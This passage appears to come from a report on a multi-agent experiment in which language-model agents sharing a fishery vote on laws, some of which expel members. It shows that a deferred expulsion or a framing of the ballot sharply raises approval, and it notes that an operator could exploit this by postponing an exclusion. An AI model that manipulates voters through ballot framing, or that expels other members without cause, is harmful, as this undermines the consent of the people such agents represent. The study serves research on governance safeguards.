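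Agents often proposed expulsion but rarely approved it. Laws that would expel an agent named in the preview made up 17 per cent of all proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of them passed, compared with 35 per cent of catch limits. Rehm then took one law from the records and asked models to vote on different versions of it. In one version, the law expelled an agent immediately, and the preview named that agent. In another, it expelled the agent only once a condition was met in a later round, so the preview showed no effects.

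| What voters saw | Immediate expulsion, victim named | Deferred expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summary | 12.3% approved | 74.3% approved |
| Full code | 4.2% approved | 35.4% approved |

Most voters had noticed the expulsion. Two thirds of those who saw the summary of the deferred version mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, as did four fifths of those who saw the code.

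Adding a sentence could have an even larger effect. When there were too few fish for everyone, 91 per cent of voters accepted their own expulsion when reminded of their duty to the community, compared with 2.5 per cent when told to pursue their own interests. A majority among such voters is weak evidence of consent, because whoever writes the ballot can strongly influence the result. If these agents voted on behalf of people, an operator could get an unpopular exclusion approved by postponing it. People respond to wording too, but they can also ask who will have to leave and complain if the answer is vague.

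Reminding voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning also reduced support for expelling another agent, by 28 percentage points. A note that the agent would not survive reduced it by only 10 points. The expulsion law met none of the three conditions. The evidence and appeals fields in the five-slot format would make such gaps easier to spot, and a community could refuse to vote on a law until its author had filled in both fields.

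However, fair procedures can't make a lake that supports four agents feed five, and a ban on expelling members who have broken no rule would leave the shortage in place. Two changes to the experiment each raised the success rate under severe scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. One let the models reason for longer, and all 11 communities that then succeeded expelled members. The other started each community with 100 units in a common treasury, which the agents could distribute by law. In ten of the 11 communities that succeeded with a treasury, nobody had to leave.
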